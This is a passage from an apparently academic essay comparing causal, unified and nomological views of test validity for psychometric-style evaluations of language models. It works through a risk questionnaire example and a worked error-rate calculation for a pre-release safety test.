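Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, and the chatbot scores low. She might use the score to support any of the following claims.

| Claim | Causal view | Unified view | Nomological view |
|---|---|---|---|
| This score predicts what the model will do | May be true even if the test is invalid | Sound if the prediction holds for the tasks and prompts in question | Supports the test if the theory predicted it |
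| This trait explains what the model does | The trait must exist and cause both the score and the behaviour | Needs a convincing case, for which interventions are good but optional evidence | The trait must have the expected relations to other measures |
| This score justifies releasing the model | Not a question of validity | Needs evidence about errors, consequences and alternatives as well as meaning | Gives no answer |

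The unified view handles prediction best because it requires the developer to state where the prediction is supposed to hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a benchmark result extends to new cases of the same kind. The test questions should be independent of the model's training, fairly represent the cases of interest, and be numerous enough. A benchmark can meet these conditions without measuring a trait.

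A test that predicts behavior can still mislead someone who doesn't know why it does. Suppose newer models describe themselves as more cautious and also gamble less, and the two tendencies have no other connection. As with the slang test, the correlation would vanish once the common cause, here release date, was held constant. The questionnaire therefore wouldn't help a customer predict which of the models released this month gambles less.

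In this example, the correlation across all models could count as support for a trait of caution in a nomological network. The causal view is right that the correlation doesn't show that caution explains the behaviour. The difference matters to a developer who wants to reduce gambling, because training the model to give more cautious answers might leave its choices unchanged.

A decision to release the model needs more than either prediction or explanation. Suppose that 5% of the models that reach a final safety test are dangerous, and that the test stops 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The probability that a model which passes is dangerous is

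(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

The same error rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends films and far too high for one that controls a water supply, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases. Of the three views, only the unified view treats this difference in acceptable error as part of validation.

### Can the views share the work?

The comparison suggests that the views answer different questions, which is the position Freiesleben and Zezulka take, following a 2009 article by Brian Hood. They regard the causal account as a theory of what validity is, and Kane's approach as a theory of how to justify conclusions from scores. In his solo paper, Freiesleben mentions a version in which networks supply the meaning of the construct, but still argues that research on language models should put networks first.

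A causal realist has good reason to distrust this arrangement. If Messick's theory only described how to find out whether Borsboom's conditions hold, evidence would count only if it bore on those conditions. Messick didn't accept that restriction, since he allowed for useful constructs that correspond to nothing real. Suppose a personality scale has stable scores, fits its network and predicts what users will complain about, but no trait in the model causes the answers. A follower of Messick could call the interpretation well supported, while Borsboom would call the test invalid. They can't both be right unless they mean different things by "valid", in which case readers need to know which meaning a researcher intends.

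The arrangement also makes it easy to choose the least demanding standard. A team could show that a score predicts behaviour and call the test "valid" in its abstract. A company could then describe the score as a trait in its publicity and cite it when releasing the model. This could happen without anyone lying, even though nobody had tested the claim about the trait.

Both problems are manageable if researchers state what they are claiming when they call a test valid. If they claim that a model has a trait that explains its behaviour, they should have to meet Borsboom's conditions. Before then, building a network is useful because it makes them say what they mean by the trait and can expose a bad test with little effort. For decisions, Kane's approach is the most practical because it lets researchers include the causal claim as one step and assess harmful consequences and errors separately.

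The claims are still not independent. A developer who releases a model needs to know how it will behave in situations that no test covered, often after further fine-tuning. If she knows only that the score predicted behaviour in past tests, she can't tell whether more training will change the score, the behaviour or both. The causal question is therefore hard to avoid when a release carries serious risks, whether or not we call it a question of validity.
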